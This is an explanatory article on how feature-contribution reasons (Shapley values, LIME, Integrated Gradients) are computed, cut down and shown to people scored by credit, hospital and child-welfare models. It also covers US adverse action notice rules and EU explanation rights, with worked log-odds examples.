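# Feature-contribution explanations shown to users: how reasons are selected, what dropping small contributions does, and whether the reasons match the model

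## What feature contributions are and how they reach users

A feature contribution is a number that measures how much one input, or feature, moved one prediction of a statistical model. In a credit model, the features include an applicant's utilization (the share of her available credit that she is already using) and her number of late payments. The prediction is the model's output for a single record, such as the probability that this applicant will default. Many systems that score people turn the largest contributions to a score into short phrases, such as "credit utilization too high", and show them next to the score as the reasons for it.

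Such scores are used in lending, hospital care and child welfare. US lenders must give their principal reasons when they refuse credit. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the nonprofit drew up with a group of banks, reports that lenders using machine learning increasingly derive these reasons from feature contributions. Hospitals score inpatients for the risk that their condition will worsen. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, the software alerts a patient's nurse and physician when a score built from 31 clinical measures reaches 65 out of 100. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a display of contributions built for child welfare screeners in a Colorado county, who see a risk score from 1 to 20 and decide which reports of abuse to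 investigate.

Readers need the reasons for different purposes. The refused applicant may have an error to correct. In FinRegLab's example, a student loan default appears on the record of someone who never had a student loan, and a vague reason would leave her unable to tell whether there was anything to dispute. The nurse and physician have to decide on treatment. If their score is a weighted sum of the older kind, they can see which measurement earned the points, but *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* also covers gradient-boosted models and neural networks, for which the reasons have to be computed first. The screener has a risk score to check against her own reading of the case. The score reflects how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years and is not a recommendation. When Zytek and colleagues watched teams of screeners work with the score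 alone, the teams tended to disregard it whenever it clashed with their intuition. One team remarked, "Wish we knew how we got to the score."

### A worked example

Take an invented lender whose model has three features and predicts default. It adds up evidence in log-odds. If p is the probability of default, the log-odds are ln(p/(1−p)), which is zero when p is 50%, negative below that and positive above. Many classifiers work on this scale because a sum of any size still converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. The lender's model is:

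log-odds of default = −3.0 + 0.03 × utilization in percent + 0.8 × late payments in the past year − 0.1 × years of credit history

This is an additive model, meaning its score is a sum of terms, here one for each feature. An applicant with 90% utilization, one late payment and 15 years of history gets log-odds of −1.0, which is a default probability of about 27%.

To divide that prediction among the features, the lender needs to compare it with a reference, which is a record or group of records that represents the ordinary case. Suppose the lender picks a typical approved borrower with 30% utilization, no late payments and 10 years of history. That borrower's log-odds are −3.1, a probability of about 4%. The contributions must add up to the difference between the two log-odds, which is 2.1.

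| Feature | Applicant | Reference | Contribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 90% | 30% | +1.8 |
| Late payments | 1 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Years of history | 15 | 10 | −0.5 |
| Sum | | | +2.1 |

Each contribution is the feature's weight times its difference from the reference, and the sign shows whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction. Her long credit history, for example, counted in her favour. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), gives the general requirement as Σφᵢ = f(x) − f(x′), where φᵢ is the signed contribution of feature i, f is the model, x is the record and x′ is the reference. Most methods that divide a prediction among features aim to satisfy it.

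The choice of reference can change which reasons appear. Suppose the lender compares the same applicant with a borrower who only just got approved, with 60% utilization, one late payment and 12 years of history. The gap shrinks to 0.6, with +0.9 for utilization, −0.3 for history and zero for the late payment, since the reference borrower has one too. The late payment previously ranked second and is now off the list, although the model and the applicant are the same. Both lists are correct for the comparison they are based on, but a person who reads "recent late payment" on a screen usually can't tell which comparison the lender made.

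Dividing a prediction among features is easiest in additive models, but even there a feature's contribution depends on the order in which the features change if the lender measures it in percentage points of default risk. Raising the typical approved borrower's utilization to 90% adds about 17 points to the default probability if utilization changes first, but about 21 points if the other two features change first. Methods based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, average a feature's contribution over all possible orders.

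The difficulty arises on any scale when features interact inside the model. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two features, applied to a record where both equal 1. If both are 0 in the reference, each feature gets a contribution of one half, because the product is 0 unless both are 1. The second feature gets all the credit if the first is already 1 in the reference.

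### One prediction or the whole model

Contributions are a local explanation, meaning they explain a single prediction. A global explanation describes the model as a whole. One common kind ranks features by how much the model's accuracy falls when an analyst shuffles each feature's values. Zytek and colleagues offered screeners both local and global explanations. The screeners marked the local view as helpful in 91.8% of the cases they analysed and never marked the global ranking as helpful.

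People easily mistake local contributions for global ones. Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*, showed people the contributions behind a car insurance price. They warn that a customer may believe a given car model changes everyone's premium by the same amount. That would be true in an additive model with a fixed reference, but their price is the product of two estimates, how often a driver will claim and how much a claim will cost, so the car's effect in euros depends on the driver.

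The assistant in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) can draw a chart called "What affected your score", which compares the applicant's details with those of an average applicant. Its developers wrote in its instructions that the chart applies only to that applicant and does not predict what will happen if she changes something. The last point confuses people. A contribution describes the distance from the reference to the present score, and it predicts what a change would do only in simple models.

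### From the model to the screen

Developers usually compute the contributions, group them, put them into words, cut the list and display what is left. Each of these five steps can lose information, and their order varies. FinRegLab describes lenders who compute a contribution for every variable, add up the contributions that belong to the same reason, sort the totals and keep the top five, with the wording of each reason settled beforehand. *FIRE* (2025), a method for explaining recommendations, cuts the list before putting the reasons into words. It keeps the features with the largest contributions regardless of sign, looks up a readable description for each, and puts these into a prompt for a fluent explanation.

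Computing contributions reduces the model's behaviour around a record to one number per feature. This loses little information in the three-feature example, although readers can't tell from the +1.8 for utilization whether the model has a steep slope or the applicant is far from the reference. It loses more when features interact, as in the multiplication example, where readers can't tell from the two halves that the features work only together.

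Grouping adds related contributions into one, which can preserve information or lose it. In FinRegLab's illustration, a refused applicant has four variables about late card payments, with contributions of 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15, followed by four variables at 0.1 each that cover credit utilization, unsecured balances and a bankruptcy. If the lender reported the top four variables, she would get four versions of the same reason and wouldn't learn that the bankruptcy counted against her. With grouping, late card payments count for 0.7, utilization for 0.2, and balances and bankruptcy for 0.1 each, so all four problems fit on the notice. But she can no longer tell whether the late payments that counted against her were on bank cards or store cards. Grouping can also hide large contributions that offset each other, since +0.4 and −0.3 in the same group add up to only +0.1. FinRegLab reports that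 lenders broadly agree that careless grouping risks obscuring how the model works.

Explanations written in words usually leave out the sizes of the contributions. The procedure in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) is typical. It splits the features into those that raised the prediction and those that lowered it, then writes a sentence that justifies the prediction by listing the features that raised it, in rank order. Unless the writer adds the figures, readers can't tell from the ranking whether the top feature contributed slightly more than the next one or ten times as much.

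Wording can also make a reason false when the numbers behind it are accurate. Credit models often learn that both very low and very high credit usage go with higher risk. FinRegLab points out that if low usage raised an applicant's predicted risk, the reason "credit usage too high" is wrong, even though usage did count against her.

The cut removes more contributions than any other step. The Colorado model has 461 features. Zytek and colleagues first displayed all of them, many with a weight at or near zero, and a participant complained, "Too many factors listed." The revised tool shows ten by default. Credit notices typically list at most four or five reasons. The sum of the contributions left out is the omitted remainder. It can be large even when each of those contributions is small, and it can point in the opposite direction from the displayed reasons. If the invented lender lists only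 what counted against its applicant, she sees her utilization and her late payment, which together contribute +2.6. The actual gap was 2.1, so the omitted remainder is −0.5, which was the only thing in her favour.

The harm done by dropping small contributions depends partly on the display. The screeners' tool has a button that restores the full list, so users can still see what was dropped. The study interface in *CoAX* (2026) includes an entry for the remaining factors beside the named ones, which at least shows readers that the list is incomplete. A letter can't be expanded, and if it gives reasons without numbers, readers can't judge how much of the score those reasons cover.

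### Convincing reasons and true ones

Even if all of these steps go well, the fact that the reasons make sense to the reader is weak evidence that they are true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it represents the process by which the model reached its prediction. Researchers had often conflated the two. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons that the judge believes are the model's own. They suggest that plausible but unfaithful reasons may be the worst case, because the judge has no cause to doubt them.

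Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from the same field. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history and do not use race. Both features are correlated with race in the available data, however, so an analyst who builds a second, simpler model to imitate the first could end up with the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." The rule might match the original model's predictions fairly well. Anyone who suspects the courts of racial bias will find it entirely believable. As an account of what the model computes it is false, since race was never an input. (The model may still treat racial groups unequally through the correlated features, but that is a different charge and calls for different evidence.)

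Rudin concludes that explanations of opaque models must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would be the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that an explanation loses information by definition, but they propose asking how faithful it is and for which inputs. Their milder position seems more useful for short lists of reasons, because Rudin's argument is strongest against imitation models. The contributions in the three-feature example are exact, but a list of two still leaves one out. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that faithfulness often conflicts with compactness, meaning that an explanation takes little effort to understand. Choosing a cut-off rule means deciding how much of one to give up for the other.

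Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that still uses essentially the 2020 definition, explains that researchers cannot observe a language model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests, which can disagree. A lender is somewhat better placed because it can rerun its own model on altered records and check whether the score changes as the reasons imply.

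Any short list of reasons therefore raises the questions of what was left out and whether the remaining reasons drove the prediction. Both are easy to answer for the invented applicant. The list leaves out a contribution of −0.5 for her long credit history. Her utilization did drive the prediction, in the sense that lowering it to the reference level of 30% would reduce her log-odds by exactly the 1.8 in the table and her default probability from 27% to about 6%. The second question is harder to answer in the multiplication example, because each feature has a contribution of one half, but setting either of them to zero makes the whole prediction zero.

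## What the reasons are for and what the law requires

US lenders give their principal reasons in an adverse action notice, which they must send when they deny credit or worsen the terms of existing credit. Congress created this duty in 1976 when it amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes three purposes of the notices. They are meant to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders are less likely to discriminate if they have to explain their decisions. They are also meant to help applicants find errors in their records and to show them where they fell short so that they can do better next time. A lender has to decide which of these purposes it is serving before it can say which contributions matter most.

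### Different purposes call for different reasons

To discourage discrimination, a notice has to give the actual grounds of the decision, whether or not the applicant can change them. If a lender could refuse someone because of her religion and write "insufficient credit history", the duty to give reasons would not deter discrimination. Shanklin and colleagues add that notices mainly discourage direct discrimination, where the lender uses the protected characteristic itself. Notices are less effective against a model that treats racial groups unequally through permitted features, because the lender can list every reason accurately without mentioning race.

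The reason "length of residence" can help an applicant find an error if the lender has the wrong move-in date on file. It is much less useful for improving her application, since all she can do is wait. Credit utilization would be more useful for that, even if it contributed less, because she can pay down a balance.

When features interact, the best ranking can also differ between the purposes. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, an applicant has a short credit history, high utilization, delinquency (overdue debt) and recent credit inquiries. The first two together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Delinquency adds 3 by itself, and the inquiries add 2.5.

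| Problem | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Shapley values split the joint effect equally between the two features that produce it, so a notice with room for two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either of those would help the applicant less than correcting her utilization. If the utilization figure was a mistake, the notice would give her no cause to check it. The argument for splitting is that the right-hand column counts the joint effect twice, so it adds up to 13.5 although the four problems raised her log-odds by only 9.5.

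This matters for at least one proposed procedure, which selects principal reasons by Shapley value. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo published it in 2022, and the bank later applied for a patent on it.

Ranking reasons by what a single correction would achieve can go wrong too. Suppose the penalty of 4 applies if the credit history is short or utilization is high, and the applicant has both problems. Correcting either one leaves the whole penalty in place, so both get a score of zero and the lender would leave out her largest penalty. Shanklin and colleagues seem right to conclude that the aim of helping applicants counts against the Shapley ranking in the first example but does not supply a rule to replace it. A lender therefore can't justify a Shapley ranking just by citing the mathematical properties of Shapley values. It has to argue that a notice should divide up responsibility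 for the score, and explain how that benefits the applicant.

### What Regulation B requires

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, implements the Act through Regulation B. The CFPB's official interpretation of the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, explains how lenders must choose and word their reasons, mostly under the heading 9(b)(2).

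The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that refuses an applicant on the basis of a scoring system may give only factors that the system scored. It must give those factors even if the applicant won't see how they relate to creditworthiness, as in the CFPB's example of "age of automobile". The lender can't replace an odd reason with one that sounds more sensible, so the rule puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility.

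A lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" even though "too short a period of residence" would be more informative. With machine learning models, the one advantage of this leniency is accuracy. In FinRegLab's example, an applicant's low credit usage raised her predicted risk. "Credit usage" would have been a true reason, but she would not have known from it whether to borrow more or less.

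The reasons must come from the part of the process that led to the refusal. Some lenders combine a score with an underwriter's judgement. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but the underwriter refuses her, the notice must give factors that the underwriter reviewed, even if the model also scored them. If her score falls in a grey band between pass and fail and the underwriter then refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages. A lender that refuses automatically on a single ground, such as a bankruptcy, must name that ground. A notice that lists the largest contributions to the score can therefore give the wrong reasons, even if the list describes the score accurately.

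The CFPB doesn't require any one method for selecting reasons, but it gives two examples. In the first, the lender calculates the average score on each factor for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. It then picks the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages. If the average for utilization was 35 points and she got 20, her shortfall is 15, which the lender compares with her shortfalls on the other factors. The second method uses the averages for all applicants instead. Because the two methods use different reference groups, they can produce different lists of reasons for the same person.

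Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to those of either example. A lender can check this fairly easily on a scorecard that awards points for each factor. A neural network has no separate score for each factor until someone computes contributions, and different ways of computing them can give different answers. When they do, it is unclear what the lender should compare its results with.

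### Leaving out no principal reason while giving about four

Under the same comment, a lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. The CFPB also says that disclosing more than four reasons is "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". A lender can easily follow both provisions when a few contributions are much larger than the rest.

They are harder to reconcile when many contributions are of similar size. Suppose an additive model produces eight contributions against a refused applicant, in log-odds: 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The four largest add up to 2.0, or 59% of the total of 3.4, and the lender has to pick one of three equal contributions for fourth place. Now suppose her log-odds were 0.25 above the highest level the lender accepts. Moving any one of the eight features to its reference level would have got her approved. That includes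 the four omitted features, so it is hard to argue that none of them was a principal reason.

The CFPB's wording suggests that a lender with six principal reasons should list all six. The CFPB forbids lenders to exclude a principal reason, whereas its remark about four reasons is a judgement about what helps applicants, and it adds that the regulation does not mandate a specific number. But the CFPB has not defined how large a contribution must be to count as principal, and both of its example methods rank the factors without setting a cutoff. A lender could therefore define its principal reasons as the four largest contributions and never break the rule against excluding one. The lenders in FinRegLab's account who sort their totals and keep the top five appear to do something close to this.

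How much harm a limit on the number of reasons does depends on the purpose of giving them. Someone who wants to improve her application may well be better off with four reasons than with eight. Someone with an error in her record needs to see the reason based on that error, which could be the fifth. Any fixed limit can also weaken the law's power to discourage discrimination, because the lender can omit a factor it would rather not disclose if that factor's contribution is small enough.

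Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, instead caps the number of reasons. A lender that relied on a credit score must disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or up to five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. A CFPB circular reprinted in the Federal Register (2024) quotes the statute's definition of key factors, which covers all relevant reasons that hurt the individual's score, listed in order of their effect. The cap can therefore leave some of them out. Disclosing these factors does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because they explain the credit score, which may be only one input to the lender's decision. A refused applicant can get the key factors and the lender's reasons for refusal in the same letter.

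### Which US rules are in force

The CFPB addressed complex models directly in two circulars that it has since withdrawn. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it said that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. In a 2023 circular, it said that lenders may not rely on the checklist of common reasons in the regulation's sample forms if the listed reasons don't accurately describe their own.

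On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the 2022 circular and, according to Shanklin and colleagues, the 2023 one. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final, since the CFPB was still reviewing the documents. The CFPB explained in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that its policy was now generally not to issue guidance. It did not dispute the analysis or conclusions of any of the documents.

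Lenders' duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the statute, the regulation and its official interpretation, so it remains after the withdrawal. Circulars tell enforcement agencies how the CFPB reads the law, and the CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* states that they impose no legal requirements on outside parties. Lenders no longer have the regulator's explicit statement that complexity is no excuse, although it is difficult to see how they could find such an excuse in the remaining text.

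The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself in a final rule of April 2026. The rule took effect on July 21, according to the *CFPB Rule Summaries* of NASCUS, an association of state credit union supervisors. It removed the effects test, under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender did not intend the harm. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. Regulation B therefore still prohibits the direct discrimination that notices are best suited to discouraging.

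### The European Union's rules

EU law addresses explanations through data protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, for example if the decision is necessary for a contract. The person can then demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

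Academics have long disputed whether she also has a right to an explanation. The drafters mentioned one in Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, but left it out of Article 22. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) argues that an explanation is a prerequisite for the right to contest, because people can't effectively challenge a decision they don't understand. This gives explanations a purpose beyond those of the US notices, because a person may accept that all her data are correct and still argue that the decision was unlawful or unfair.

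Article 15(1)(h) offers a firmer legal basis. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a formula or an algorithm would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have led to a different result might be.

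Feature contributions often don't supply that last kind of information. A lender that sent only the Shapley values in the table above would not tell the applicant that correcting her utilization would lower her log-odds by 4. But the court did not prescribe one form of explanation, and unlike the CFPB, it gave no guidance on how many reasons to include.

Companies sometimes object that explanations would reveal trade secrets. The GDPR's preamble gives trade secrets some protection, but State and colleagues note that official guidelines do not allow companies to refuse all information for this reason. Under the 2025 judgment, a company that objects must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

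Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates a further right. When an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system, anyone significantly affected can ask it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This can include decisions that a person makes using the system's score.

### How legal experts judged SHAP displays

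State and colleagues tested whether common explanation methods would satisfy GDPR specialists. They contacted around thirty experts, received nine valid questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews. They asked the experts to imagine being the in-house legal consultant of a bank that refuses credit automatically. The researchers had trained the bank's model, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), on German credit data. It refused anyone with a risk score of 0.5 or more.

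All nine experts saw a global chart made with SHAP, a family of methods and a software library for estimating Shapley values. Each also saw two of three types of local explanation. Eight saw local SHAP charts. The other two types were DiCE, which shows altered versions of the customer's record that would have led to approval, and LORE, which gives one rule for the refusal and another for a different outcome.

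The experts found the global chart unhelpful for understanding the decision and unsuitable for contesting it. One complained that it didn't refer to the customer's case. Like the Colorado screeners, the experts preferred local explanations, but they disagreed about the local SHAP charts. One thought the charts made the model understandable, while two called them potentially misleading. A small majority thought the charts said too little about the reasons for the decision. The experts were evenly divided on whether the charts would let a customer contest the decision effectively. One saw some value in them because customers would "know where to further inquire".

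The altered records from DiCE did slightly better on that point, with a small majority judging them suitable for contesting a decision. This fits the court's suggestion, but only six people saw the records. State and colleagues chose participants for their expertise and do not claim that the results generalize.

Some of the complaints were about charts and would not apply to a written notice. Several experts thought customers would understand plain text better. Replacing the chart with four short phrases would address that objection but also remove information from an explanation that a small majority already found insufficient.

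The experts agreed most strongly that local SHAP charts were inadequate for checking whether a decision was lawful and fair, and they also judged DiCE inadequate for this. The researchers had told them to treat the explanations as provided by the bank, and the study assumed that the explanations matched the model, so inaccuracy was not the problem. An explanation of one refusal does not show how the bank treated other applicants, and a customer who suspects discrimination usually needs that comparison.

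## Computing the contributions

Regulation B lets lenders compute contributions by any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the CFPB's two examples. The main methods give largely similar results on simple models, but different results when features interact or are correlated. Even a single method can rank the same applicant's features differently depending on a few settings the lender has to choose.

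### Linear models

In a linear model, the weight-times-distance rule from the three-feature example also works when the reference is a group. The lender then measures the distance from the group's average:

φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of feature i, xᵢ is the applicant's value and x̄ᵢ is the group's average value. The contributions add up exactly to the difference between the applicant's score and the group's average score, and the lender doesn't need to estimate anything. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, shows that a linear model's Shapley values reduce to the same formula if the features are independent.

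### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, imitates a complex model near one record with a linear model and reports the linear model's coefficients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any classifier, since it only needs to run the model and see the output. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe the default version for numerical data in tables, which works as follows:

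1. Split each feature's range into bins (four by default) that hold equal shares of the training data.
2. Generate thousands of artificial records by picking a bin at random for each feature and drawing a value from it.
3. Run the model on every artificial record.
4. Recode each artificial record as ones and zeros, with a 1 for every feature that falls in the same bin as the applicant's value.
5. Give more weight to records that share more bins with the applicant. The weight is exp(−m/2ν²), where m is the number of features in a different bin and ν is a setting called the bandwidth.
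6. Fit a linear model that predicts the scores from the ones and zeros, using these weights. Its coefficients are the contributions.

Suppose the invented lender's four utilization bins average 10%, 30%, 55% and 85%. The applicant's 90% falls in the top bin, which starts at 70%. With enough samples, LIME gives utilization a coefficient of 0.03 × (85 − 31.7), or about 1.6, where 31.7 is the average of the other three bins. Those bins act as the reference, although nobody chose them for that purpose. An applicant with 72% utilization would also get 1.6, because the result depends only on the applicant's bin.

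Garreau and von Luxburg prove that when the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's weights, and features the model doesn't use get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. They also find that some bandwidths reduce the coefficient of an important feature to zero, and that explanations of decision trees can contain misleading artefacts.

LIME's coefficients don't generally add up to the prediction gap. Lundberg and Lee attribute this to LIME's weighting, which its designers chose by rule of thumb. The original version of LIME also picks a fixed number of features before estimating their final coefficients. The other features never get coefficients that could be added up, so it is hard to tell how much a short list leaves out.

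### Shapley values

The Shapley value dates from a 1953 paper on dividing the payoff of a game among its players. For a model with d features, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't include feature i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have the applicant's values. The last bracket is the change in output from adding feature i to S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in S come before feature i if the features are added in random order.

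Suppose a model has two features that interact, utilization and late payments. The log-odds of default are −3.0 when both features are at their reference values. They rise to −2.0 if only utilization changes to the applicant's level, to −2.5 if only late payments change, and to −0.5 if both change.

| Order | Utilization adds | Late payments add | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization first | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
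| Late payments first | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Each feature gets half of the extra 1.0 that the two add only in combination.

Lundberg and Lee argue for this rule because it is the only additive method with three properties. The contributions add up to the prediction gap. A feature missing from the input gets zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its contribution does not fall. Their proof applies to a given v, but most of the choices discussed below are about v itself.

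An exact calculation requires v for all 2ᵈ sets of features. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, and the Colorado screening model has 461. One alternative is to average over a random sample of orders. Another is KernelSHAP, which fits a linear model to ones and zeros much as LIME does, but with different weights. Lundberg and Lee derived these weights so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the fit includes every set, though in practice KernelSHAP uses a sample of sets. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact Shapley values quickly, but it works only for models built from such trees.

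KernelSHAP makes its contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, even when the individual contributions are rough estimates. A lender that checks only the total will therefore miss the sampling error, which can affect which of two similar contributions appears in the list of reasons.

### Integrated Gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, a method for models whose output changes smoothly, such as neural networks. It moves from the reference to the applicant in a straight line, so that all features change at once. At each point it measures how steeply the output rises with each feature, and it accumulates these slopes along the way:

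φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here x′ is the reference, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the applicant. The contributions add up to the difference between the model's predictions for the applicant and the reference. Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, so the computed contributions add up to this difference only approximately. Using more steps brings the total closer.

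Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can give different contributions, neither of which seems wrong, even when both use the same reference and both sum to the difference between the applicant's output and the reference output. For example, a model might multiply the first feature by the square of the second, with both features equal to 1 for the applicant and 0 in the reference. Shapley values give each feature one half, because the output is zero unless both are present. Integrated Gradients gives the first feature one third and the second two thirds, because the output rises twice as steeply with the second feature all along the straight line from the reference to the applicant.

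The 2017 paper also claimed that its method was the only one with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples, and they give revised sets of properties that only this method satisfies. Both this method and the Shapley value are unique under their own assumptions, so a lender can't use a uniqueness proof to choose between them.

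In practice, the choice of method mostly depends on the type of model. FinRegLab reports that lenders with neural networks tend to use Integrated Gradients, while those with gradient-boosted trees often use a version of TreeSHAP. Integrated Gradients would be useless for trees because their output changes in jumps and has a slope of zero between them.

| Method | Adds up to the prediction gap? | Exact or estimated? |
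|---|---|---|
| Weight times distance (linear models) | Yes | Exact |
| LIME | Not in general | Estimated from artificial records |
| Shapley value over all sets | Yes | Exact, up to about 20 features |
| KernelSHAP | Yes, by construction | Estimated from a sample of sets |
| TreeSHAP | Yes | Exact, for tree models only |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes, with enough steps | Numerical approximation |

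### Filling in absent features

To compute v(S), a lender has to run its model as if it didn't know some of the applicant's features. Most models can't run with blanks, so it has to fill them in. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways:

- **Conditional:** average the model's output over people who share the applicant's known values. If the known feature is three late payments, the utilization figures come from people with three late payments.
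- **Independent** (often called interventional): take the absent values from a reference group, whatever the applicant's known values are.
- **Single reference:** copy the absent values from one reference record.

Averaging single-reference contributions over a whole group gives the same result as the independent approach with that group. The conditional approach gives different results whenever features are correlated.

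Suppose a model receives utilization and card balance as inputs but uses only utilization. High utilization adds 2 to the log-odds. Half of all applicants have high utilization, and the same half have high balances. A refused applicant has both, so her log-odds are 1 above the average. The independent approach gives utilization the full 1 and the balance zero. The conditional approach gives each 0.5, because knowing either one reveals the other.

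*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) examines 26 explanation methods that work by removing features and argues that only the conditional approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. This is a good argument for using that approach to measure how much information each feature carries, but a weaker one for using it in adverse action notices. The CFPB requires reasons to describe the factors actually considered or scored, and a lender that listed "card balance" in this example would name a factor that had no effect on the score.

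The independent approach has a different weakness. It can combine one person's balance and credit limit with another's utilization, which creates an impossible record because utilization is the balance divided by the limit. The contributions then depend partly on how the model treats records unlike any it was trained on. Dishonest developers can exploit this. Sarpong and Commey describe research in which a model discriminated against real people but not on the artificial records that LIME and KernelSHAP generate, so the explanations looked harmless.

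Swapping related features together is a partial remedy. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, always swap balance, limit and utilization as one block, though they don't check whether combinations of different blocks are plausible. Sarpong and Commey recommend the independent approach as the default for tabular data, with a discussion of the conditional results where features are correlated for structural reasons. That seems right for notices, because a lender can reduce the problem of impossible records, whereas crediting unused features is built into the conditional approach.

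You can't tell from the name "SHAP" which approach someone used. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using conditional expectations, then suggested assuming that features are independent to simplify the calculation. One version of TreeSHAP draws values for absent features from a reference dataset, and the other relies on how the training data split inside the trees.

### Choosing the reference group

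FinRegLab reports that many SHAP tools by default compare each person with a random sample of the data used to develop the model. Many lenders instead use approved applicants, because the notice is meant to explain a refusal. Others use everyone who applied, and some use the highest score the model can give.

The reasons for the invented lender's applicant (90% utilization, one late payment, 15 years of history) already changed between two references, and two more references, the average applicant and the best possible record, widen the range of reasons. Suppose the lender refuses most people, and its average applicant has 65% utilization, 1.5 late payments and 9 years of history. The best possible record has 0% utilization, no late payments and 40 years of history.

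| Reference | Utilization | Late payments | Years of history | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all applicants | +0.75 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.25 |
| Typical approved borrower | +1.8 | +0.8 | −0.5 | +2.1 |
| Borrower who only just got approved | +0.9 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Best possible record | +2.7 | +0.8 | +2.5 | +6.0 |

When the applicant is compared with all applicants, her contributions have a negative sum because she is a better risk than the average applicant. She was still refused and wants to know why her score wasn't good enough, but these contributions explain why it is better than average. This can happen at any lender that refuses a large share of applicants, yet the CFPB gives the average of all applicants as one of its two examples.

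A reference near the pass mark makes sense because a refused applicant only had to reach that mark. The borrower who only just got approved also had a late payment, so the applicant's late payment can't explain why the lender treated them differently. The typical approved borrower was well past the pass mark, so comparing her with him counts differences she didn't need to make up. However, removing her late payment would have lowered her log-odds by 0.8, more than the whole gap of 0.6 between her and the borrower who only just got approved. The comparison with the typical approved borrower is more useful to an applicant who wants to know everything that would have helped.

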